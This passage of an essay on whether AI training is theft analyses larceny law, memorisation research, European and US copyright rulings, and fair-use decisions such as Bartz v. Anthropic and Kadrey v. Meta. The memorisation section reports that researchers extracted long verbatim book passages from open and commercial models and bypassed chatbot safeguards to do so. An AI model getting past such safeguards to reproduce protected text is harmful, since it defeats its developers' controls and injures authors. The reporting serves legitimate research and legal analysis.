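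This line can produce strange results. Orrick's *Printing Hard Copies of Stolen Source Code* (2013) compares Aleynikov with Samarth Agrawal, who also took trading code from his employer but printed it on paper. The same appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld Agrawal's conviction in *United States of America v. Samarth Agrawal*, with one judge partly dissenting. According to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Reverses Convictions in Data Theft Prosecution*, federal courts apply the Act once a thief takes any tangible item, even one that would be worthless without the information on it. The Act could therefore cover someone who took a memory stick of valuable manuscripts from a publishing house, but might not cover someone who emailed himself the same files.

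New York then prosecuted Aleynikov under a state law against copying secret scientific material. The legislature had passed it in 1967, after a commission noticed that larceny covered a spy who stole blueprints but not one who photographed them and left them in place. Aleynikov argued that he had not meant to deprive Goldman of anything. Fahey answered, "Appropriation does not imply depriving another of property", and said that New York's definition of larceny treats the two as alternatives. Aleynikov's intent to keep control of his copy permanently was enough.

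This is the American ruling most helpful to the theft claim. In New York, at least, a developer cannot defeat a larceny charge just by showing that it never wanted the author to lose the book. The state also added computer data to its definition of property in 1986. But larceny there still requires taking, obtaining or withholding property from its owner, and the commission's example of the photographed blueprint suggests that copying alone does not do that. Prosecutors charged Aleynikov with unlawful copying rather than larceny, under laws the legislature had written because it doubted larceny covered such conduct.

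In *Oxford v. Moss* (1979), an English court considered whether information can be stolen. Moss, an engineering student at Liverpool University, had obtained the proof of an exam paper. He meant to return the paper, so he was charged with stealing the confidential information on it. The court held that information was not intangible property under the Theft Act. The ruling would not settle a case about a novel, since a copyright is a recognised legal right in a way that the contents of an exam are not.

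The Canadian case *R. v. Stewart* is broader. During a drive to unionise about 600 employees of the Constellation Hotel in Toronto, Wayne Stewart offered a security guard money for their names and addresses, which the hotel treated as confidential. The guard reported the offer, according to Quimbee's *Regina v. Stewart*, and prosecutors charged Stewart with counselling theft. The trial judge acquitted him, the Ontario appeal court convicted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada restored the acquittal in May 1988.

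Justice Antonio Lamer set two conditions for theft: a person must be able to own the thing, and it must be possible to take or convert it in a way that deprives the victim of it. Confidential information met neither condition. When it is copied, the owner loses only its confidentiality, according to Mondaq's *The Past and Future of Canada's Criminalization of Trade Secret Theft*. A copyright would easily meet the first condition, but it is hard to see how infringement could meet the second. Arguing that the loss was temporary would not help a prosecutor, because the Canadian offence already covers temporary deprivation.

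A Saskatchewan judge applied the same test in *R v Maurer* (2014), which *Il est impossible de voler des données informatiques* (2025) reproduces. While repairing a woman's computer, a man copied nude pictures of her to his own machine, and he later posted them online. The prosecution based both charges on the theft of the data. The judge called his conduct "despicable" but acquitted him because the woman still had her pictures. Parliament was already considering a separate offence of distributing intimate images without consent.

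Cross offers an explanation for this pattern in *Trade Secrets, Confidential Information, and the Criminal Law* (1991). He thinks it is circular to ask whether information is property, because judges call it property when they want to grant the remedy. A decision like *Carpenter* therefore should not control a case under a different law. He prefers to distinguish use value, which the owner gets from having the information, from monopoly value, which the owner gets from being the only one who has it. Theft laws protect use value, which copying leaves intact. Cross was writing about secrets, but the distinction suits books even better, because a novelist gets little from owning a copy of her own novel and a great deal from being the only person who may sell copies.

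### One novel, obtained five ways

Suppose a developer wants the Messina novel for a training set and could get it by any of the routes below. In each case, its engineers end up with the same text and train on it in the same way.

| Route | Larceny? | Copyright infringement? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting a paperback | Yes, against the bookshop | Not by taking it; scanning it infringes unless fair use applies |
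| Buying a paperback and scanning it | No | The scan infringes unless fair use applies |
| Downloading it from a shadow library | No | The download infringes unless fair use applies, and that defence is weaker here |
| Copying it from an open web page | No | The saved copy infringes unless the owner permitted it or fair use applies |
| Getting past a paywall | Probably not, though other laws may apply | As for the open page, with a possible further wrong for breaking a digital lock |

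A person who shoplifts a novel meets every element of larceny, but the victim is the bookshop. The novelist may even have earned a royalty when the shop bought the book.

A developer that buys a paperback owns the physical book and may cut off its spine to scan the pages, but the scan still needs a legal justification.

After the download, the shadow library still has its file and the novelist still has her manuscript, so nobody has lost an object. The exception would be a file that traces back to a stolen original, which raises the question in Blackmun's footnote. Infringement is much clearer, because the developer has made a copy from a source that had no right to offer one. If the developer's software also uploads pieces of the file to other users, as file-sharing programs commonly do, the developer is distributing the book too.

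On an open web page, the novelist's server sends the text to anyone who requests it, so reading it there is not a taking without consent. Whether that consent also covers storing the text for training is a question of permission under copyright law.

Paywalled text is the hardest case. Larceny still fits poorly because the site keeps its text, but getting past a paywall without paying resembles sneaking into a cinema. Many states punish that as theft of services, and the Model Penal Code's version covers people who use deception or other means to avoid paying for admission to an exhibition. A court might or might not extend this to a web page. A developer might also be charged under computer-access laws. The federal trial judge dismissed a charge of that kind against Aleynikov because Goldman had authorised him to use its system, but a developer with no subscription would lack that defence.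 However, some paywalls send the whole article to every visitor's browser and only hide it, and it is less clear that reading the hidden text is unauthorised access.

The developer trains on the novel in all five cases, including the one in which it buys the paperback, but commits larceny in only one, so the larceny must be in how it got the book, not in the training. The judge who found Anthropic's training lawful drew a similar line in copyright law when he refused to excuse the company for downloading and keeping pirated books.

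## Whether training takes anything from a text

A novelist still has her novel after a developer trains a model on it, so training can take her property only if copying her wording counts as taking it. Engineers do most of that copying before training begins, and people disagree about how much of the wording remains in the model when training ends.

### Where the copies are

This table follows one novel from a website to a chatbot's reply.

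| Stage | Does a copy of the novel exist? | Who holds it? |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Yes, a complete one | The developer, or whoever assembled the collection |
| Storage | Yes | The developer |
| Cleaning and tokenising | Yes, often a new file for each pass | The developer |
| Loading text for training | Only fragments, for a moment | The developer |
| Adjusting the weights | Usually very little of it, but nearly all of a few books | The developer |
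| Release | Whatever the weights retain | The developer alone, or everyone who downloads the weights if it publishes them |
| Output | Occasionally a passage, very rarely most of the book | The user |

Hardly anyone disputes that developers hold complete copies before training starts. Even the law professor Matthew Sag, who is sympathetic to their legal position, accepts that storing training text triggers the author's exclusive right to make copies. In *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (2024), he explains that a developer could train without storing the text, but that this is uncommon. Engineers want a file they can clean and reuse. They also use the stored copy to remove duplicates, which is one of the better protections for authors because it makes the model less likely to memorise text.

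During training, the software loads fragments of text into memory and then discards them. The Copyright Act doesn't count fleeting reproductions as copies, and Sag argues that these fragments are discarded quickly enough to qualify. A federal appeals court reasoned the same way in 2008 about a cable company's buffer, which held about a second of television at a time. Sag is probably right, but this makes little practical difference because the developer still has the source file on disk.

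Someone could therefore believe everything developers say about how models learn and still conclude that the developers copied every book in the collection. But that copying happens when the dataset is built. Anyone who thinks training itself takes something has to show that an author's wording ends up inside the model.

### Patterns and expression

Sag has done more than most to develop the argument that training usually takes nothing from a text. In *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology* (2009), he coined the term "nonexpressive use" for copying that never communicates the author's expression to the public, and argued that such copying should not generally infringe. American courts have decided several cases that way without using the term. They allowed a plagiarism checker to store students' essays and Google to scan millions of library books to build a search index. But they ruled against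 TVEyes, a monitoring service whose subscribers could watch ten-minute clips of Fox News, because the clips gave viewers Fox's expression.

Sag extended the idea to language models in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023). His later essay illustrates it with the phrase "the girl with the dark", which an untrained model is as likely to complete with "propeller" as with "hair". After training on enough text, the model is more likely to choose "hair", and no single book accounts for the change. Sag sees this as more like a student learning than a monk copying a manuscript. He makes an exception for models that memorise heavily and that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on a small number of copyrighted works.

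Sag's factual claim that the weights mostly hold abstract patterns, which no author owns, could defeat the second premise. His claim that nonexpressive copying should be lawful doesn't address that premise, because it excuses the copies in the dataset and so accepts that they were made.

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) argues that Sag's reasoning works for software that detects plagiarism or measures sentiment, because such software does not compete with authors, but fails for models that can generate expressive works. Brauneis's *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (2024) distinguishes three senses in which people use the word "expression."

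Taking something from a text can mean using its author's creative choices, and Brauneis argues that training plainly does this. OpenAI had told a court that its models learn facts, along with grammar and syntax. Brauneis replies that developers want output that appeals to people and choose training material accordingly. His best evidence comes from image generators. Developers trained Stable Diffusion on pictures with captions that name thousands of artists, many of them alive, and use terms such as "impressionist" and "vivid". In one large set of these captions, the most common word apart from articles and prepositions is "stock", as in stock pictures, which the generators are likely to replace.

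"Expression" can also mean enough of the author's work to infringe copyright if someone else publishes it. A model's output rarely contains that much. The same is true of most novels by people who learned from other novels, yet those people have no general right to copy the books they learn from. Or "expression" can mean what a reader feels. A computer presumably feels nothing when it processes a novel, so training is nonexpressive in this sense. Brauneis doesn't think this should matter legally, because copyright protects works that people learn from as well as works they enjoy. The first American copyright statute, passed in 1790, was an act "for the encouragement of learning".

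Brauneis is right that training uses more than facts and grammar. A model that had learned only those would write very dull prose, which is not what companies are trying to sell. But a writer doesn't own her style, so the premise is true only if the weights contain the wording itself.

### How much of a book stays in the weights

Researchers mostly detect memorisation through extraction, which means getting a model to output the text. If the model produces a long enough run of a book word for word, coincidence is not a believable explanation. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. The words also have to come from the model, not the prompt. If someone types in the first line of a Harry Potter novel and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the output is not evidence of memorisation.

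The most careful measurements are in Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The researchers tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection. They moved a window of 100 tokens along each book, ten characters at a time, which for *The Great Gatsby* makes about 27,000 overlapping windows. For each window they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

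p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each term is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. The product shrinks quickly, so a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would get the whole run right only about once in 200 attempts. The researchers counted a run as memorised if p was at least 0.1%. They then calculated the share of the book that fell inside at least one such run.

To check that a threshold of one in a thousand wasn't too generous, they tested it on novels published after the models were trained. In one of these, no run of text reached even a trillionth of the threshold, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

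Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* and about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Every model in the study had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training. The figure was below 2% for most of the 200 books. Llama had memorised about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3.

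The 96% measures how much of the novel the weights hold, and it does not mean that the model recites the book whenever someone asks. If the test requires at least an even chance of reproducing each run of text exactly, the figure falls to 43%. But when the researchers gave Llama only the opening characters, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had software search for the most likely continuation, they got a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. Mark Lemley, one of the study's lead authors, has represented AI companies in copyright cases, and this result must have been unwelcome to them.

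Researchers don't fully understand why a model retains one book and not another, but repetition is clearly part of it. Quotations from popular books appear all over the web, and models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had memorised the same much-quoted passages of *Beloved*. Larger models usually retain more than smaller ones. Developers' choices also matter. Two Chinese models about the size of Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*, and Meta's newer models generally retained more than its older ones of similar size.

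Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, so the open-weight results may not apply to them. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied only the opening sentence or so of each book and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. For the same Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter. They had to bypass safeguards to get Claude and GPT-4.1 to begin, but not Gemini or Grok. They also recovered more than 94% of *1984* from Claude.

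Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less, and none of the models reproduced even the beginning of *The Duchess War*, a romance by Courtney Milan. The researchers had picked most of the books because Llama was known to have memorised them, and they mainly reported the best run for each, so these figures don't show how much could be recovered from an ordinary book. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, the length of a short story.

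*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported a higher figure, finding that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. People planning lawsuits have asked Cooper about citing it, but Cooper thinks the measurement is invalid. It counts any match of five words, such as "two cups on the table", and pools the matches from 100 attempts at every excerpt, which for a typical book yields about a hundred times as much text as the book contains. Some of those matches will be coincidence, and the paper has no control experiments to show how many, so the 85–90% figure is unreliable evidence. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of several hundred words, are real, and fine-tuned models may well have memorised a great deal.

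The best estimate is that a model retains very little of an average book's wording. Even 2% of a 90,000-word novel is only 1,800 words, and some of those would be the copyright page and any famous quotations. The 200 books probably overstate the average, because half of them were not chosen at random and included many well-known titles. But the method does miss some memorised text. When the researchers gave Llama longer passages of *Beloved* to continue, the measured share of memorised text rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. An author can't learn much about their own book from the average. Each book has to be tested on each model, which is why Cooper and colleagues think class actions are a poor way to bring claims about memorisation.

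### Munich and London

In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a trained model contains copies of its training data, and they reached opposite conclusions.

The German case concerned nine song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, complained that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple requests. On 11 November the Regional Court in Munich found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in OpenAI's models and held that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The judges noted that the models gave the tokens in the lyrics very high probabilities, "often close to 100%", as Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports. Cooper and colleagues multiplied together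 the same kind of probabilities.

OpenAI relied on a European exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. The court ruled that a lyric stored in a finished model no longer serves any analysis. Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, had gone further, arguing that the exception doesn't cover generative training at all. GEMA won an injunction, disclosure of information and damages, but the court rejected a claim that ChatGPT had harmed the songwriters by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). OpenAI appealed in early December, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026).

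In the London case, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim, about the training itself, because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. Its remaining argument, set out in Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, was about imports. English law forbids importing or dealing in an article that one has reason to believe is an "infringing copy". On 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, as Julian Wilkins (2025) explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works", as quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*.

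In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in Britain would have infringed, according to Adde (2026). This argument did not depend on finding Getty's photographs in the weights. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December, saying that the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models, Tobitt (2025) reported. She also wanted her order to record that she had not ruled on whether the training infringed, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Hogan Lovells lists both this case and GEMA's as pending on appeal.

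Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the evidence. Song lyrics are short and appear on many websites, so models are likely to memorise them. Smith's test is whether the model stores the work, and she might well rule against Meta if she saw the Harry Potter results. The Munich court would have had little evidence of memorisation if GEMA had sued over *Sandman Slim*.

Stable Diffusion did retain Getty's watermark, though. The model at one time generated pictures with the mark on them, and Smith found that this infringed Getty's trade marks in limited circumstances, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*. The watermark presumably appeared in the training data far more often than any single photograph did.

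### The comparison with a human reader

Defenders of AI training often say that a model only reads and learns from other people's books, as every writer does. The comparison holds for most of what a model retains. Readers come away with techniques, moods and a sense of how stories go, but they forget nearly all the wording, and nobody needs permission for that. In the 1930 case that Learned Hand decided, the screenwriters had studied a synopsis of the play, according to Brauneis, and their studio still won.

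The comparison with human learning holds less well for how the developer gets the text, since reading a book does not create another copy. People who make copies in order to learn can also infringe copyright. Researchers at Texaco photocopied scientific articles to read later, and in 1994 a federal appeals court held that this was not fair use, partly because publishers had begun to sell licences for such copies. Brauneis points out that human authors usually buy most of the works they learn from or sit through advertisements to see them. A developer that downloads a pirated library does neither.

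Training also differs from human reading in scale. A trillion tokens is about 740 billion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day nearly 17,000 years. Brauneis argues that copyright law leaves reading unrestricted because it assumes readers have human limits, and that training exceeds those limits. This is a good reason to doubt that the freedom to read was meant for machines, but a weaker reason to say that training takes something. If one person takes nothing by learning from a novel, it is hard to see how a machine takes the novel by learning from a million others as well. Scale mostly affects how much the learning harms writers, who now have to compete with the result.

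Exact recall is a bigger problem for the comparison with human learning. Few people can recite a novel, but melodies are easier to remember, and musicians have lost copyright cases over tunes they copied without realising it, as George Harrison did over "My Sweet Lord". So even for people, learning something innocently is no defence to reproducing it.

Still, an actor who learns a new play by heart has not stolen it, and he infringes nothing until he performs it in public. A developer could say the same of a model that has memorised a novel but never outputs it. But a model's weights, unlike an actor's memory, are a file that can be copied and sent to strangers. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B. If the model counts as a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, those downloads could amount to a million unauthorised copies of the novel.

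## Whether the copying was permitted

Few novelists agreed to let developers copy their books, so the third premise holds if "unauthorised" means only without the owner's consent. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright", so the law permitted the copying, even without consent, if it was a fair use.

### The four factors

Section 107 lists four factors, and judges weigh them together without a fixed formula. The party that copied must prove that its use was fair.

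The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Since 1994, when the Supreme Court ruled on a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", judges have mostly asked whether a use is "transformative", meaning it adds something new, with a further purpose or different character. In 2023 the Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and photographers license such pictures to magazines for the same purpose. Developers say the purposes differ in their case because people read a novel for pleasure but use a model to draft emails or write code. Authors answer that a model can also write novels.

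The second factor is the nature of the work. Novels get more protection than factual writing, and unpublished works more than published ones. This factor usually favours authors but seldom decides a case.

The third factor is how much of the work the copier used. Developers use all of it, which can count against them, but judges ask whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose. They also ask how much reached the public, which is why Google could scan whole books for a search engine that displayed only snippets.

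The fourth factor is the effect on the work's potential market or value. The Supreme Court has called this the most important. An author can argue that a model's output copies the book, that the developer should have paid for a training licence, or that the model floods the market with rival books. American judges have so far disagreed most about the last argument.

### One company and three kinds of copy

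In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California ruled on a suit by three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. His order of 23 June 2025 describes in unusual detail how Anthropic got its books. In January or February 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic knew that all of these copies were pirated. Alsup wrote that the company wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

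Anthropic later became uneasy about training on pirated books for legal reasons, but it kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and turned to distributors and retailers. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

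Anthropic argued that all this copying had a single purpose, which was training. Alsup disagreed and ruled on three uses separately.

He found the training "exceedingly transformative" and fair. He reasoned that everyone reads books and then writes new ones, and that it would be unthinkable to charge people each time they drew on something they had read. He assumed in the authors' favour that the models had memorised their books almost word for word. That did not change the result, because software filtered the models' output before it reached the public, and the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user. He added that they could bring a different case if it ever did.

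Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, for a narrower reason. Anthropic had bought each book, each digital copy replaced one paper copy, and no evidence showed that the scans had left the company. Alsup held that the Copyright Act gives authors no right to a higher price for a change of format.

Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use, with every factor counting against it. Anthropic had kept the books for any purpose that might come up, including books it had decided never to train on, and hundreds of engineers could access them. Each pirated copy replaced one that the company could have bought. He also doubted that any developer could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought a copy. He called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the developer trained on the copy at once and then deleted it. But he said he did not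 need to decide the case on that rule, so later judges can ignore it.

Alsup was deciding only Anthropic's request for judgment without a trial, so he read the evidence in the authors' favour. He scheduled a trial on the pirated copies, but Anthropic settled first.

Both sides of the copyright debate disliked parts of Alsup's ruling. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, accuses him of glossing over market harm in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, but welcomes his ruling on the pirated books. The criticism has some force. Alsup compared the risk of competing books to "training schoolchildren to write well", but AI can produce books far faster than schoolchildren can.

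### What Alsup meant by "theft"

People who believe the theft claim can quote Alsup. He wrote that Anthropic had many places to buy books "but it preferred to steal them", and that it "stole the works for its central library". On his last page, he wrote that if Anthropic later bought a book it had taken from the internet, the purchase would "not absolve it of liability for the theft".

Alsup made no legal finding of theft. The authors had sued for copyright infringement, and the only question before him was whether the uses were fair under section 107. He cited no theft statute and did not ask whether Anthropic meant to deprive anyone of anything. The liability on that last page is for infringement, and he goes on to discuss statutory damages in the same sentence. For the purposes of the motion, Anthropic accepted that it had acted in bad faith. Alsup wrote that this "is not the basis for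 this decision", though he noted that it would matter to willfulness.

His language is still evidence of ordinary usage. A federal judge with decades on the bench used "steal" to describe a company downloading books it could have paid for, and few readers would have found the word strange. But he applied it only to getting and keeping the pirated books. In the same order he held that training on books was lawful, so *Bartz* supports the charge that Anthropic stole books much better than it supports the charge that training is theft.

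### Whether a pirated source spoils the training

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court, the Northern District of California, treated pirated books quite differently. Thirteen authors had sued, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz.

Meta had first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. The company found that individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the rights to license books for AI training, and that no organisation licensed those rights on their behalf. In October 2022 Meta downloaded Library Genesis to see whether its books were useful for training. In spring 2023, after the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, it decided to train on them. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of shadow libraries. Meta obtained at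 least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books from these collections.

The authors argued that nobody can make fair use of a pirated book. Chhabria replied that this "begs the question", because the fair use test is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful. He judged each download by its ultimate purpose, training, which he found highly transformative. Similarly, he thought that a researcher who downloaded books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries would almost certainly be making fair use of them. Downloading from pirate sites could still count against a developer if it helped those sites, for example by earning them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of that.

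The facts of the two cases differ. Anthropic kept books it never meant to train on, while the evidence suggested that Meta downloaded books only for training. But the judges also disagree about the law. Under the view Alsup expressed in an aside, Meta's downloads would infringe even if Meta had trained on the books and deleted them the same day. Chhabria is right that calling the downloads "piracy" can't settle the question. Alsup is more persuasive about the market, because a developer that wants a copy of a book is an ordinary customer for it, whatever it plans to do with the text. Chhabria thought that losing isolated sales to AI developers was too small a harm to outweigh a purpose as transformative as training.

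Chhabria did not decide whether Meta had infringed copyright by distributing books. Meta had downloaded books with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that by default can also upload pieces of a file to other users. An engineer had written a script to stop uploads after a download finished, but it apparently did not stop them during the download. The authors argued that Meta must therefore have distributed some books to strangers. Neither side had asked for judgment on that claim, and distribution is a separate right that needs its own defence.

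### Whether a flood of rival books counts as harm

Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training, but he opened his order by asking whether training on protected works without permission is illegal, and wrote that "in most cases the answer will likely be yes".

Chhabria rejected two of the authors' theories of market harm. The first was that Meta's model, Llama, could reproduce their books. Neither side's expert had got it to output more than 50 tokens of any plaintiff's book, which fits the later finding that Llama had memorised almost none of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The second was that the authors had lost licence fees for training. He considered this circular, because a copyright owner always loses the fee for the use in dispute, so counting that loss would make the fourth factor favour the owner every time. Alsup had also held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market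 for training licences.

The third theory, market dilution, is that a model can produce endless books that copy nobody's wording but compete with the books it trained on. Chhabria reasoned that a machine-written romance replaces a human-written one when someone buys it instead. He thought such competition would probably do little harm to famous authors or memoirs, because readers want those particular authors, but could badly hurt gardening guides, news and the typical romance or spy novel. AI books might not reduce the market for Agatha Christie, he wrote, but they could prevent "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed.

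The thirteen authors had barely argued this. They had not mentioned dilution in their complaint, and they offered no analysis of the markets for their books. Meta's expert had found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on their sales. To take the issue to a jury, the authors needed evidence on several points:

- whether Llama could write books that compete with theirs, or would soon be able to;
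- which books those were, and whether readers bought them instead;
- how much worse off the authors were than they would be if Meta had trained only on text it was free to use.

Chhabria therefore gave Meta judgment, but warned that the ruling did not show that Meta's training was lawful. He wrote that these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments". The ruling binds only the thirteen of them, and his endorsement of dilution is not binding because Meta won anyway. *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025), from the Authors Alliance, a non-profit that favours broad access to knowledge, noted that he had also asked repeatedly about a flooded market at the hearing, which was a strong hint to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

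The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, had already endorsed dilution in a pre-publication report on generative AI training, released on 9 May 2025, though it admitted that this was "uncharted territory". The Office concluded that training on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, and that some uses will be fair and others not. It thought that knowingly using pirated books should count against a developer but not settle the matter. The government dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the release, and she sued to keep her job. Some Democrats linked her removal to the report.

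Critics object that copyright has never protected authors from lawful competition. Matthew Sag argued in 2024 that only infringing outputs should count under the fourth factor, and Meta and a group of law professors made the same argument to Chhabria. The Office's report does not bind any court, and both California judges rejected its view that lost licence fees for training can count where a market for licences exists or is likely to develop.

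The statute gives dilution some support, because it refers broadly to "the effect of the use upon the potential market". Causation is harder to show, because any one novel adds almost nothing to a model's abilities, and the model would flood the market just as well without it. Chhabria answers that judges must ask what would happen if the conduct became widespread, and Supreme Court precedent supports him. An author would still have to show how much worse a model trained only on licensed and public-domain books would be at writing rival novels, and that evidence would be expensive to produce.

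### Thomson Reuters and the legal search engine

The only decision so far from a federal appeals court concerns a much smaller company, a start-up called Ross Intelligence. Ross built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. It competed with Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, and Ross then got Westlaw's material indirectly.

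According to Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, Ross trained its software on about 25,000 memos that it had hired a company called LegalEase to write. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The writers framed the questions using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that its editors place above each opinion. The passages they labelled "great" were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote used for the question.

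Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in the District of Delaware, first left most of the dispute for a jury. In his February 2025 opinion, he explained that closer study had convinced him that his earlier ruling "had not gone far enough". He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the court opinions, and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that the writers had copied 2,243 of the headnotes. He also ruled that the use was not fair. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) described this as the first American ruling on fair use in AI litigation. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Bibas found that the first and fourth fair use factors favored Thomson Reuters and the second and third favored Ross.

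| Factor | Anthropic, training | Anthropic, scanned purchases | Anthropic, pirated library | Meta, training | Ross, training (trial court) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developer | Developer | Owner | Developer | Owner |
| Nature of the work | Owner | Owner, slightly | Owner | Owner | Developer |
| Amount used | Developer | Developer | Owner | Developer | Developer |
| Market effect | Developer | Neutral | Owner | Developer, on the evidence given | Owner |
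| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair | Fair | Not fair |

In every column the first factor matches the result. The fourth does too, except where it was neutral.

Bibas noted that the case before him involved only non-generative AI. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised that distinction. It is awkward because Ross's software returned only public-domain text, so no user saw a headnote. If copying is harmless when the author's expression never reaches the public, as Sag has long argued, Ross had a better claim to that defence than the maker of a chatbot that writes prose. Alsup thought the distinction weakened Ross's case, because its product did the same job as Westlaw, while Claude writes something new.

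At the appeal hearing in June 2026, Ross's lawyer told the judges that the ruling put in doubt "the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit, 2026, transcript). On 29 September, Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the three-judge panel that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The panel held that the headnotes had the small amount of creativity that copyright requires. It also held that Ross's use was unfair, because Ross had set out to compete directly with Westlaw by using the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched to it. The panel also wrote that Ross's system was "not a generative AI" and would not create any new expression.

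The panel ruled that Ross's use of 2,243 headnotes to build a direct competitor wasn't fair. TechSpot's *A court just ruled* (2026) described the ruling too broadly in its headline, as a finding that training an AI on someone else's editorial work isn't fair use. On appeal, Ross did not contest that the memo writers had copied headnotes, or that it was responsible for what they did.

The decision still matters to chatbot makers. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argues this from the rights holders' side, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reach almost at once. A developer whose product replaces the works it trained on looks more like Ross than one whose product does something else. Newspapers can make the comparison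 with Ross more easily than novelists can, especially now that they can quote Greg Brockman calling OpenAI's products "largely substitutive". But the decision binds only federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, and the main OpenAI cases are pending in New York.

The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ruling mainly for its treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. A one-sentence statement of a legal rule is a plausible example, since editors generally follow the court's language. If the panel was wrong about merger, Ross took nothing that Thomson Reuters owned, and the question of fair use does not arise.

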